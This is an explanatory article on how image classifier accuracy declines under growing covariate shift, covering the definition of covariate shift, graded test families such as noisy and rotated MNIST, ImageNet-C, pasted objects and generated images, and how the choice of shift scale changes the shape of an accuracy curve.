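# How image classifier accuracy falls as covariate shift grows, and how to measure it

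## Covariate shift and what it means for it to grow

Covariate shift is a change in a statistical model's inputs between training and use, while the rule that links each input to its correct output stays the same. A covariate is an input variable. In image classification, the inputs are pictures and the outputs are labels such as "dog" or "7". Covariate shift occurs, for example, when a program trained on sharp photographs has to label blurred ones, because the correct label for a photograph of a dog is still "dog" when the photograph is blurred. The program's accuracy usually falls as the new pictures differ more from the old. The term dates from a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

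### Noisy digits

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, built a small example from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They made eleven test sets from the same 10,000 images, leaving one set clean and adding random noise to every pixel of the other ten. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.08 to 0.80 in steps of 0.08. They set any resulting pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

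A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, here the ten digits. Its accuracy is the share of test images for which it returns the correct label. The chance level is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the image, which is about 10% when ten digits are about equally common. Li and colleagues took a neural network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted its final layer to clean digits only. Some of the resulting accuracies, with the test sets numbered D0 (clean) to D10 (noisiest):

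| Test set | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D6 | D8 | D10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of noise | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Mean accuracy (%) | 98.4 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 13.5 | 11.6 | 10.8 |

The first step of noise costs almost 29 percentage points, and from D6 onwards the classifier does little better than guess.

Each figure in the table is a mean over three training runs, each of which trains one model. Two runs with the same data and method can produce different models because training involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the images. The seed is the number that fixes those choices. Runs may also differ in their hyperparameters, the settings that the experimenter picks before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.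 The standard deviation measures how far the runs' scores typically lie from their mean. Runs that score 68%, 70% and 72% have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (using the formula that divides the summed squared distances by one less than the number of runs).

### The definition and its neighbours

Behind any set of labelled images stands a distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible pair of an image x and a label y. Write p for the training distribution, from which the training images come, and q for the test distribution. Test images drawn from p are in-distribution (ID), and images drawn from a different q are out-of-distribution (OOD). Each distribution splits into two factors: p(x), which says how often each image occurs, and p(y|x), which gives the probability of each label once the image is known. Covariate shift is the case in which

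q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x).

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons.

Under covariate shift the labelling rule stays the same, so a classifier's accuracy changes only because the mix of images changes. Let f be the classifier and let a(x) be the probability that its answer on image x is correct, p(y = f(x) | x). ID accuracy is the average of a(x) over images from p, and OOD accuracy is the average of the same a(x) over images from q. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of neat digits and 60% of smudged ones. Its accuracy is 95.1% on a test set where one digit in ten is smudged, and 71.7% where seven in ten are.

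A change in p(x) gives no reason to change a prediction based on the correct p(y|x), as Amos Storkey points out in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). A classifier that used the true p(y|x) for every image could still lose accuracy if q contained more ambiguous images, but no other classifier would do better. The avoidable losses come from models that fit p(y|x) well only where the training data were dense.

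In label shift, by contrast, the proportions of the labels change, q(y) ≠ p(y), while the images within each class look the same as before, q(x|y) = p(x|y). Suppose that on chest X-rays taken during an epidemic, a faint shadow appears in 20% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. If one patient in ten is sick, a patient with the shadow has a 31% probability of being sick. If half the patients are sick, that probability rises to 80%. So p(y|x) changes even though the disease looks the same. When images determine their labels with certainty, p(y|x) is always 0 or 1 and doesn't change, so a change in class proportions can count as both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) accordingly separates "pure" covariate shift, which leaves the label proportions unchanged, from a "mixed" form that changes them. The noisy digits keep their label proportions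 because every test set is made from the same original images.

In concept shift, the images stay the same and their labels change, so q(x) = p(x) but q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from radiology. After 2020, doctors might label certain patchy opacities on a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia, when earlier they would have labelled them as bacterial pneumonia. A classifier could not detect this change from the images alone.

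*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected definitions of covariate shift from the literature and found one under which p(y|x) does change, the opposite of the usual meaning. The condition that p(y|x) stays fixed is easy to overlook, and one of the paper's own examples of covariate shift breaks it. In that example, the two classes form bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5 in training, and the second centre moves to 0.5 at test time. The paper concludes that the best dividing line between the classes moves too. But that line depends only on p(y|x), so if it moves, p(y|x) has changed. If the classes are equally common, a point at −0.25 most probably belongs to the left class before the move and to the right class after it.

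Moreno-Torres and colleagues also reserve the term for problems in which x causes y. Handwritten digits fit that restriction awkwardly, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the image then causes the annotator to label it a 7. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2021) drops the causal requirement and defines covariate shift for image classifiers by the two probability conditions alone. That definition is more workable here because a digit classifier has to reproduce the annotator's label.

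### Putting shifts in order

Describing how a shift grows requires more than one q. A graded shift family is a series of test sets D0, D1, ..., DK in which D0 has no shift and each later set has a stronger shift of the same kind than the set before it. A set's index d is its degree of shift. The noisy digits form such a family with K = 10.

The degrees of shift need only put the test sets in order. Li and colleagues consider one type of shift at a time and allow any numbers that preserve this order, so relabelling D0, D1, D2 and D3 as 0, 1, 10 and 11 would lose no information. The order is enough to state that accuracy falls between D2 and D3. Claiming that D4 has twice the shift of D2, or describing how steeply accuracy falls per degree, also requires a distance between distributions and a reason to prefer that distance to others.

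Published benchmarks often number their levels of image damage from 1 to 5. Within one software package that applies such damage, the numbers rank the severity of one kind of damage, but they are not amounts, and equal numbers from different packages are not comparable. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compared packages and found that level 3 could be barely measurable in one and severe in another.

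The order of shift levels is better justified for noise than for rotation. Ignoring pixels clipped at the ends of the scale, adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.24 turns a D4 image (noise 0.32) into a D5 image (noise 0.40), because the variances add. D5 images therefore cannot be easier to read than D4 images for a reader who knows the noise level. But a digit turned by 80 degrees keeps practically all the information in the upright one, so rotated images are ordered by angle alone.

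### Digits that nobody can read

Enough added noise makes the digit in an image unrecognizable. The image's label in the test set may still be 3, but the image no longer determines that label. Covariate shift requires p(y|x) to stay the same, and a toy case can show exactly how this requirement fails here.

Strictly, two members of the family with different noise levels differ in p(y|x) as well as in p(x), because the same brightness is weaker evidence of the class when the noise is stronger. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with true brightness 0 in class A and 1 in class B. The classes are equally common, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation s is added to the brightness. By Bayes' rule, an image with observed brightness 0.7 belongs to class B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(0.7 − 0.5)/s²)), which is 99% when s = 0.2 and 58% when s = 0.8.

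Storkey's chapter gives this structure its own name, domain shift. The label y depends on a hidden clean input x0. We observe only x, a transformed version of x0, and the transformation may differ between training and test. The relation between y and x can therefore change even though the relation between y and x0 stays the same. Domain shift describes noisy digits more accurately than covariate shift does, but covariate shift works as an approximation as long as a careful reader could still name nearly every digit.

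As a result, accuracy has a ceiling. In the one-pixel case, the best possible rule is right 99.4% of the time at s = 0.2 and 73.4% at s = 0.8, so part of any decline would be unavoidable. Real digits have hundreds of pixels and stay readable under much larger shifts. At D4, where the network in the table scored 25.6%, Li and colleagues got 89.1% from the same pre-trained network after fitting its final layer to images from D0 to D4. Most of the loss at D4 therefore comes from the classifier, not from missing information. The refitted network reached only 13.3% at D10, which leaves open how much information is lost there. Testing human readers, or classifiers trained on D10 images, would give a better estimate of the ceiling.

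Discarding unreadable images can change a dataset's label proportions. Storkey mentions handwritten characters as an instance of this selection bias. People who clean a dataset may discard the illegible examples, and some characters are illegible more often than others. Natural photographs can also be hard to label, even without added noise. Djolonga and colleagues remark that the label given the image may be hard to define in ObjectNet, a test set of objects in odd poses and cluttered scenes, and they count that set as going beyond covariate shift.

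Large enough rotations violate the definition of covariate shift in a different way. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a legible 9, so if the test set still labels it a 6, the labelling rule has changed.

### Images that could never have occurred in training

The other difficulty arises even with the mildest noise. Clean MNIST digits have a plain black background, so an image with grey speckle in nearly every pixel has zero or almost zero probability under the training distribution p. It lies outside the support of p, the region where p puts its probability. Since p(y|x) is the joint probability of x and y divided by the probability of x, outside the support it is zero divided by zero. The condition q(y|x) = p(y|x) is therefore meaningless there, and no amount of training data could confirm or refute it.

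*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves the point in general form. The conditional probability is fixed only where the training distribution has mass, so its average over a test distribution that extends beyond that region can take any value. Earlier theory bounded a model's test error by its training-distribution error plus a term for the change in inputs and a term for the change in labelling. When the supports don't match, the labelling term is arbitrary and can't be estimated from samples. Chen and Xia replace it by matching test inputs to training inputs so that the total distance, plus a term that smooths the matching, is as small as possible, and then measuring how much the labels in each pair differ. This quantity is always well defined, but it measures something somewhat different from a change in labelling. If a noisy 3 happens to lie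 nearest to a clean 8, the pair adds to the measured change even though the labelling itself has not changed.

Work on image classification usually avoids this problem by making an assumption about the task. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) start from a wider distribution of all the images one wishes to classify. For cats and dogs, it covers every possible picture of either, and the training and test images are parts of it. They assume that the probability of each label given the image is the same in every part. A cartoon dog then counts as a dog because that is what the people who set the task mean by "dog", even if no cartoon could have appeared among the training photographs. The assumption is harmless for cartoons and light noise, where people would agree on the labels. It is weakest where people would disagree, as with the unreadable digits.

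### What two scores leave open

Many evaluations report one ID accuracy and one OOD accuracy, but curves of very different shapes can pass through those two points. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which strengthens weather effects such as snow and fog in small steps, found that accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and fell from 2.0 onwards. OOD-CV, a set of real photographs with labelled weather conditions, can be used to measure only a single OOD accuracy, which would not have shown this plateau.

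The ambiguity also affects comparisons between models. Li and colleagues tested two versions of the same network architecture on digits rotated by up to 100 degrees. One was pretrained on ImageNet and the other was CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on captioned images. Both had their final layer fitted to upright digits only. On upright digits, the ImageNet version scored 98.5% and CLIP 98.2%. At the strongest rotation they scored 34.3% and 34.2%, well above chance. Halfway along, at D5, they scored 68.1% and 55.4%, a gap that testing only at the two ends would have missed. Finding out how accuracy behaves between two measured points, or beyond the second, requires more test sets.

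## How test sets with increasing shift are made

Researchers make test sets with increasing shift by altering the pixels of existing images, pasting objects onto backgrounds, sampling from a generative model, or sorting real photographs. Every method has drawbacks. For example, altering pixels with a formula controls the shift exactly but often produces unnatural images, and real photographs seldom differ in only one way.

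### Altering pixels

The simplest method applies a formula to every image in an existing test set. Li and colleagues made the noisy digits described above in this way, under the name NoisyMNIST. They built three more families with similar formulas, where d is the degree of shift:

- RotatedMNIST turns each digit through an angle of 10d degrees. The family ends at 80 degrees in some experiments and at 100 in others.
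- NoisyImageNet15 takes ImageNet photographs of 15 kinds of bird and adds the same noise as NoisyMNIST.
- LR-ImageNet15 (for "low resolution") shrinks the same bird photographs to a width of 256 × 0.8^d pixels, then enlarges them to 256 × 256. The images keep their size but lose fine detail. At D10 the intermediate image is only about 27 pixels wide.

The table gives the accuracy of one network on all four families. It is a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design, pre-trained on ImageNet and with its final layer fitted to unshifted images only. (The earlier figures for noisy digits came from a different architecture.)

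| Accuracy (%) | D0 | D2 | D4 | D6 | D8 | D10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyMNIST | 98.4 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| RotatedMNIST | 98.5 | 94.7 | 80.3 | 55.0 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| NoisyImageNet15 | 97.7 | 85.5 | 61.7 | 37.1 | 23.9 | 17.2 |
| LR-ImageNet15 | 97.9 | 91.6 | 84.1 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 32.9 |

With the same noise formula, accuracy at D4 is 12.4% on digits and 61.7% on birds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the network had to recognise digits with features it had learned from ImageNet photographs. Still, it shows that the same noise setting can be harder on one set of images than on another.

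As with the digits, Li and colleagues use the same 750 bird photographs at every degree, so no set is harder merely because its originals are harder. Reusing the photographs also makes small drops in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 88% because 20 correct answers become wrong and 5 wrong answers become correct. The standard error of that drop, a measure of its typical sampling error, is about 0.7 percentage points. With 750 new photographs at each degree, it would be about 1.6 points.

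Applying a formula to a photograph doesn't change which bird it shows, so the label stays valid as long as the image is legible. The more finely the classes are divided, the less an image can be degraded before people can't tell them apart. The 15 bird classes include the brambling, the goldfinch and the house finch. In a photograph reduced to 27 pixels across, a person might easily see a bird but be unable to say which finch it is.

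Some formulas also add artifacts to the image. Rotating a photograph, for example, leaves empty corners, and a classifier might react to those as well as to the rotation. Rotating a digit on a black background avoids this problem because the corners blend into the background.

### Fifteen corruptions at five levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied pixel formulas on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took ImageNet's validation images, labelled photographs kept out of training, and damaged them in 15 ways, which they call corruptions. The resulting dataset is ImageNet-C.

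| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the validation set at five severity levels each, which makes 75 damaged versions. With the clean images as D0, each corruption gives a series of five test sets with increasing shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the damage as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing", so some images at the upper levels may be unrecognizable.

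Some corruptions reduce accuracy far more than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, labels 56.5% of the clean images correctly. Averaged over the five levels, its accuracy is 43.5% under brightness changes and 7.7% under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with false colours. Plotting both corruptions on one axis marked 1 to 5 would wrongly suggest that they are equally strong at each level.

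Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the damage within a level. Each foggy image, for example, has its own pattern of fog, as it would in real fog. A classifier therefore can't do well just by coping with one pattern. The variation also means that an individual image can become easier from one level to the next, even if the next level is harder overall.

ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Djolonga and colleagues note that the dataset's images are also cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. A fair D0 would go through the same cropping and compression without the corruption. Otherwise, the first step of the accuracy curve includes a small loss from cropping and compression.

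Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because a classifier trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four other corruptions for use while developing a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. The formulas also allow finer steps than the five published levels. *CNS-Bench*, for instance, tests contrast at seven levels.

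### Pasting objects onto backgrounds

Pixel formulas act on the whole image, so they can't make a dog smaller without changing the lawn around it. To vary objects separately from their backgrounds, Djolonga and colleagues built the dataset SI-Score. They cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of OpenImages, a public collection of photographs with object outlines. They pasted each object onto two of 867 nature photographs and varied its size, location or rotation.

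| Property varied | Values | Held fixed | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1% to 100% of the image area, in 1% steps | upright, centred | 92,884 |
| Location | 441 points on a 21 × 21 grid | upright, 20% of the area | 479,184 |
| Rotation | 18 angles from 1° to 341°, in 20° steps | centred, at each of four sizes | 39,540 |

Turning these grids into graded shift families requires an order and a starting point, D0, for each factor. Rotations have to be ranked by the smallest turn from upright (1, 19, 21, 39 degrees and so on), because an angle of 341 degrees is only 19 degrees from upright. Locations form a two-dimensional grid with no single order, so the experimenter has to choose one, such as distance from the centre. Sizes have an order, but none is an obvious D0, because ordinary photographs show objects at many sizes.

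The labels come from OpenImages. To keep them accurate, Djolonga and colleagues kept only classes that correspond to ImageNet classes and removed objects that OpenImages marks as partly hidden or cut off. They also manually removed badly outlined objects, as well as backgrounds in which something else stood out, such as a single animal. In the size and rotation sets, they kept an image only if at least 95% of the object lay inside the frame.

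The 95% rule can change the mix of objects from one angle to another, because a long object such as a flute fits the frame at some angles and sticks out at others. Pairing 614 objects with two backgrounds and 72 combinations of size and angle would give 88,416 rotation images, but the published set has 39,540, so part of any change in accuracy may come from which objects remain. Comparing only object-background pairs that appear at every angle would remove this problem.

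Djolonga and colleagues could not apply the same rule to the location set, because it would have removed almost all images with objects near the edge. They required only that the object's centre lie inside the frame, so at least a quarter of each object remains visible. Their results were similar when they excluded objects that were less than 50% or less than 75% inside the frame.

SI-Score images show cut-out objects on unrelated landscapes, which ImageNet photographs seldom resemble. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, even an image with a centred object is therefore shifted from the training data before the object is rotated or shrunk. A curve of accuracy against rotation in SI-Score measures the effect of rotation added to that initial shift.

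Rendering scenes from 3D models gives similar control and avoids the pasted look. But each class needs its own 3D model, and *CNS-Bench* points out that conventional rendering handles weather such as snow poorly.

### Moving through a generator's latent space

A generative model is a network trained on real images to produce new ones. Friedman and Chowers use one that takes a class y and a latent code z, a long list of random numbers, and returns an image G(z, y). The same code and class always give the same image, and a small change in the code changes the image only slightly. The set of all possible codes is the latent space.

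They draw the codes for training images from one region of that space and the codes for test images from another. One version of their data imitates CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The other imitates ten ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. Each version has three kinds of shift:

- In the extend shift, training codes cover half of a sphere, and test codes cover a growing part of it, up to the whole.
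- In the overlap shift, test codes also cover half of the sphere, but that half tilts away from the training half by an angle θ.
- In the truncation shift, the codes are random draws multiplied by a factor R, which is larger for the test images than for the training images.

(The printed formula for the extend shift needs its two inputs swapped. As it stands, it gives the same code every time at 90 degrees, where it should give codes from the whole sphere.)

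Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region. For two half-spheres tilted by θ degrees from each other, that share is θ/180, or 11% at 20 degrees. Their sampling formula takes a random direction and moves it halfway towards the centre of the half-sphere, which doesn't spread codes evenly. The CIFAR-10 version has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and in so many dimensions a random direction is nearly always about 87 to 93 degrees from the centre. Moving it halfway therefore puts nearly every training code about 43.5 to 46.5 degrees from the centre.

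After a tilt of 20 degrees, the test codes lie about 48 degrees from the training centre, outside the narrow band that the training codes occupy. The two sets of codes barely overlap, although the nominal overlap is 89%, so the stated intensity does not describe where the codes fall. The test sets are still in order of increasing shift, because the distance between the bands keeps growing with θ.

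This method has an advantage over pasted objects because the training and test images come from the same generator, which makes D0 a true in-distribution set. Friedman and Chowers report that the shifted images look much like the unshifted ones to a person, yet every classifier they tested lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the distance from the training images. The drawback is that the shifts have no everyday meaning, so nobody can say whether a camera in use will produce images that match a tilt of 20 degrees in latent space.

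Friedman and Chowers label each image with the class they gave the generator. They describe no check that the image still shows that class. They report that the strongest truncation setting for the ImageNet version, R = 1.1, produced conspicuous artefacts, and they usually left those images out. If milder settings also produce a few images that nobody would recognise, they appear in the accuracy curve as classifier mistakes.

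### Turning up a named effect

*CNS-Bench* uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, which generates images from written descriptions, to make shifts that people can name. Adding "in heavy snow" to a description is a crude way to make a shift, because the phrase is either present or absent and adding it can rearrange the whole scene.

The benchmark therefore uses LoRA adapters. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, stores a change to a network's weights in compact form. If θ now stands for the generator's original weights and θ_LoRA for the stored change, the adjusted weights are

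θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

Increasing the scale s strengthens the shift, and at s = 0 the generator works as before. During training, each adapter learns the difference between the generator's response to a class name alone and its response to the class name with the shift added. The benchmark has a separate adapter for each pairing of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 shifts, 1,400 in all. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoon, painting, tattoo and plush toy. The other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm.

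The published test sets use six scales, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Images of one scene start from the same random noise at every scale. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion turns noise into an image over many steps, and the early steps determine the layout, so the adapter stays off for the first quarter of the steps. As a result, a dog usually keeps its pose and position as the scale increases and the snow around it deepens.

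Images made at a higher scale show a stronger shift on average, but not in every case. The benchmark's developers used CLIP to measure how well each image matched a description of the shift, and the match improved in 73% of the half-unit steps in scale. People said they could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at s = 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. If accuracy barely falls at low scales on these data, the reason may therefore be that many images have hardly changed yet.

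Generated images also differ from ImageNet photographs before any shift is applied. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly labelled 68% of the unshifted images generated from ordinary text descriptions. The developers then gave the generator a new "word" for each class, fitted to that class's ImageNet photographs, and accuracy rose to 74%. They used these words to generate all further images.

### When a generated image loses its class

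A pixel formula alters a photograph of a known object, whereas a generator draws a new one, guided by both the class and the shift. When s is large, the shift can change the generated object so much that it no longer clearly belongs to the class. The benchmark's instructions to annotators include examples of an insect shaped like a ladybird but without black spots, and a supposed saxophone that nobody would recognise as one.

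To measure the problem, the developers generated snow and cartoon images and discarded the scenes that had already failed at s = 0. That left 2,966 images at each scale. They accepted easy cases automatically if they matched the class description and several classifiers recognised them, and two people judged each of the rest. The number of images that clearly showed their class fell as follows:

| Scale s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
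|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly in class | 2,966 | 2,955 | 2,906 | 2,740 | 2,498 | 2,110 |
| Share (%) | 100 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 84.2 | 71.1 |

At the strongest scale, 29% of the images no longer clearly showed the class in their label. Measured accuracy would therefore fall on unfiltered images even if a classifier recognised every object that was still clear.

The benchmark filters its images with four checks and removes any image that at least two of them flag. Two checks use CLIP to compare the image with a written description, one naming only the class and the other naming the class and the shift. The other two compare the image with its unshifted version, one using CLIP's image features and the other using features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. None of the checks uses a network trained on ImageNet, because such a network might make the same mistakes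 as the classifiers under test.

The developers compared this filter with one that uses only CLIP's match between image and text:

| Filter | Out-of-class images removed (true positive rate) | Good images removed (false positive rate) | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text match | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Four checks | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Both filters catch about nine in ten of the bad images. But out of 1,000 good images, CLIP matching discards 360 and the four checks discard 120, and most of the discarded images are hard ones. The choice of filter can therefore make the measured drop in accuracy too small or too large. After CLIP filtering, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell less with the shift than it did on images that people had checked. With the four checks, the decline was close to that on the human-checked images, and with no filter it was much larger.

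A scene enters the final benchmark only if its images at all six scales pass. Of 420,000 generated images, 192,168 remain, with 32,028 at each scale. Every scale therefore has the same scenes and class proportions, much as Li and colleagues reuse the same originals. The rule also favours scenes whose objects stay recognisable under a strong shift, which affects the selection of images at s = 0 too.

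One ResNet-50's accuracy on the final sets, averaged over all 14 shifts, is 91%, 90%, 89%, 85%, 80% and 72%. The same network scores 80.2% on ImageNet's real validation photographs. The filter explains only part of the difference, because the real set covers 1,000 classes and the generated one covers 100. Still, 91% is not a good estimate of the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Some images that do not show their class still get through. People checked 300 random images from the finished benchmark and found 3 such images (1%). These failures are probably concentrated at the stronger scales. If all three came from the strongest scale, which supplies a sixth of the images, the failure rate there would be about 6%.

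A filter can't fix labels that are ambiguous by design. The classifiers in *CNS-Bench* choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including "comic book". A classifier that calls a cartoon dog a comic book is marked wrong, though the answer is partly reasonable. *CNS-Bench* suggests this as one reason why many classifiers fail abruptly on cartoons at about s = 1.5.

### Sorting real photographs

Real photographs avoid the doubts about realism, but someone has to find an order in images that already exist. OOD-CV, the set of weather photographs mentioned earlier, shows how little there may be to sort. Its labels say only that an image involves weather. The developers of *CNS-Bench* used CLIP to divide the 500 weather images further, and tested a ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's own training images:

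| Weather | Images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7 |

The rows group images by kind of weather rather than severity, so light and heavy snow share a row. Splitting them by severity would leave very few images in each step. The fog row already has only 24 images, of which 15 were classified correctly. Its accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the 8-point gap between snow and fog could easily be chance.

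The OOD-CV photographs also differ in more than weather. The same network did better on generated snow, rain and fog than on these photographs. *CNS-Bench* attributes the difference to other features of the photographs, such as poor image quality, small size and partly hidden objects. This is plausible, since the set does contain such images, but generated weather may also be milder or tidier than real weather, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

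Test sets can differ in unintended ways even when they are meant to match. ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set, built by trying to repeat the original collection procedure. Djolonga and colleagues report that every model still lost accuracy on it, and that later research traced the drop to statistical bias in the collection process. If an attempt to reproduce D0 can fail, photographs gathered in different years or places will probably differ in many ways at once.

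Photographs could be sorted by any of several recorded properties, each of which can affect the labels as well as the images. For example, researchers could show annotators each photograph with a class name and sort the photographs by the share of annotators who say the name fits. The test sets would then range from clear examples to doubtful ones. Accuracy would probably fall along the series, but so would agreement about the correct answer, so the drop in accuracy would overstate the classifier's errors.

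Sorting images by the year they were taken would change how objects look, which is the intended shift, but probably also how often each class appears. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of cars and 75% of telephones. Its accuracy is 85% if the two are equally common and 79% if telephones make up 80% of the images, even though neither class has become harder to recognise. Using the same number of images from each class at every step, or averaging the accuracies of the separate classes, would remove this effect.

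When test sets are ordered by household income, the meaning of a class can vary between them, which balancing can't fix. Photographs of stoves, for example, might range from a built-in cooker to an open fire with a pot over it. If annotators disagree about whether the fire is a stove, the series contains some concept shift as well as covariate shift. Having the same annotators label the images from all the steps in random order, under one written definition, would at least keep the labelling rule constant.

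### Control, realism and labels

*CNS-Bench* compares sources of test images by whether they are realistic, can be made in large numbers, and allow gradual shifts. It credits collected photographs with realism alone, pixel formulas with numbers and gradual shifts, and its own method with all three. Adding the labels to the comparison gives a less favourable view of generated images:

| Method | Control over the shift | Realism | Labels |
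|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel formulas | exact, with steps of any size | varies by formula | safe until the needed detail disappears |
| Pasted objects | exact for size, location and angle | low, with cut-outs on unrelated scenes | safe if enough of the object stays visible |
| Latent regions | exact for codes, but without everyday meaning | close to the generator's own training images | assumed correct |
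| LoRA adapters | gradual on average, uneven for single images | high, with the generator's biases | dependent on a filter that also selects images |
| Sorted photographs | weak, since other properties change too | full | open to changes in frequency and meaning |

Pixel formulas and pasted objects are the safest choice for tracing the shape of an accuracy curve, because label errors are rare and easy to spot. Real photographs are needed to show whether losses of that size would occur in practice, even if they supply only one or two points. Generated images can help connect these two kinds of test. *CNS-Bench* reports that further training a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and ImageNet images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. The generated styles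 evidently have something in common with the real ones, though the gain doesn't show that any particular scale matches a particular strength of real style.

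## What the scale of shift measures

The horizontal axis of an accuracy curve can show the scale of shift in several ways. Li, Hong and colleagues, for example, shrank bird photographs and enlarged them again (LR-ImageNet15). An experimenter could plot their strongest test set by its rank in the family, which is 10, or by the setting that produces the damage (the operation's parameter), which is an intermediate width of about 27 pixels. The experimenter could also measure how much the photographs have changed to the human eye, or how far they lie from the classifier's training images.

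A rank is an ordinal scale, so only the order of its values has meaning. Parameters, perceived change and distance are metric scales, on which the gaps between values also have meaning. Each is measured in its own units, and equal gaps in those units may have unequal effects on a classifier.

### The same results with different spacing

The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy on the shrunken birds against two scales, each of which describes the shrinking exactly. The shrink factor is 256 divided by the intermediate width, and the number of pixels removed is 256 minus that width.

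| | D0 | D2 | D4 | D6 | D8 | D10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 97.9 | 91.6 | 84.1 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 32.9 |
| Shrink factor | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| Points lost per unit of shrink factor | – | 11.2 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Pixels of width removed | 0 | 92 | 151 | 189 | 213 | 229 |
| Points lost per 10 pixels removed | – | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

Accuracy declines fairly steadily when plotted against the shrink factor, by 7 to 11 points per unit. If the same accuracies are plotted against the pixels removed, they barely change at first and then drop steeply. Removing the last 10 pixels lowers accuracy more than 20 times as much as removing the first 10.

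Calculus shows what a change of spacing can alter. Let A be accuracy and let t = g(d) be a new scale, where g always increases with the degree d. By the chain rule,

dA/dt = (dA/dd) / g′(d).

Changing the scale of shift from d to g(d), where g′(d) is positive, changes a falling curve's slope, but the curve still falls. If g′ varies along the axis, a curve that bends downwards can become one that bends upwards. If the scale is the accuracy lost so far, every falling curve becomes a straight line. A straight line is therefore informative only if the experimenter chose the scale without looking at the accuracies.

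Changing the spacing of test sets along the shift axis does not affect comparisons between models on the same test set. If one model leads at D4 and another at D6, their curves cross between those sets on every scale. If one model loses twice as many points as another between D4 and D6, that ratio also stays the same. But spacing changes how steep a drop looks, so a claim that accuracy "collapses suddenly" needs a reason to prefer one scale. Spacing also changes averages over a stretch of the axis, because it determines how much each test set counts.

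### Settings and the damage they do

The operation's parameter is the easiest metric scale to reproduce, since anyone with the formula can make the same images. But its units are partly arbitrary. Standard deviation and variance describe noise equally well, yet doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance.

Published severity levels replace a corruption's parameter with a rank. To measure how much each level degrades an image, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* applied ImageNet-C's corruptions to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compared each corrupted image with its original. One of its measures is LPIPS, which compares the neural network features of two images and is meant to approximate how different they look to people. Higher values mean a larger difference.

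| LPIPS at severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Contrast | 0.171 | 0.242 | 0.339 | 0.489 | 0.598 |
| Zoom blur | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.431 | 0.458 | 0.449 |
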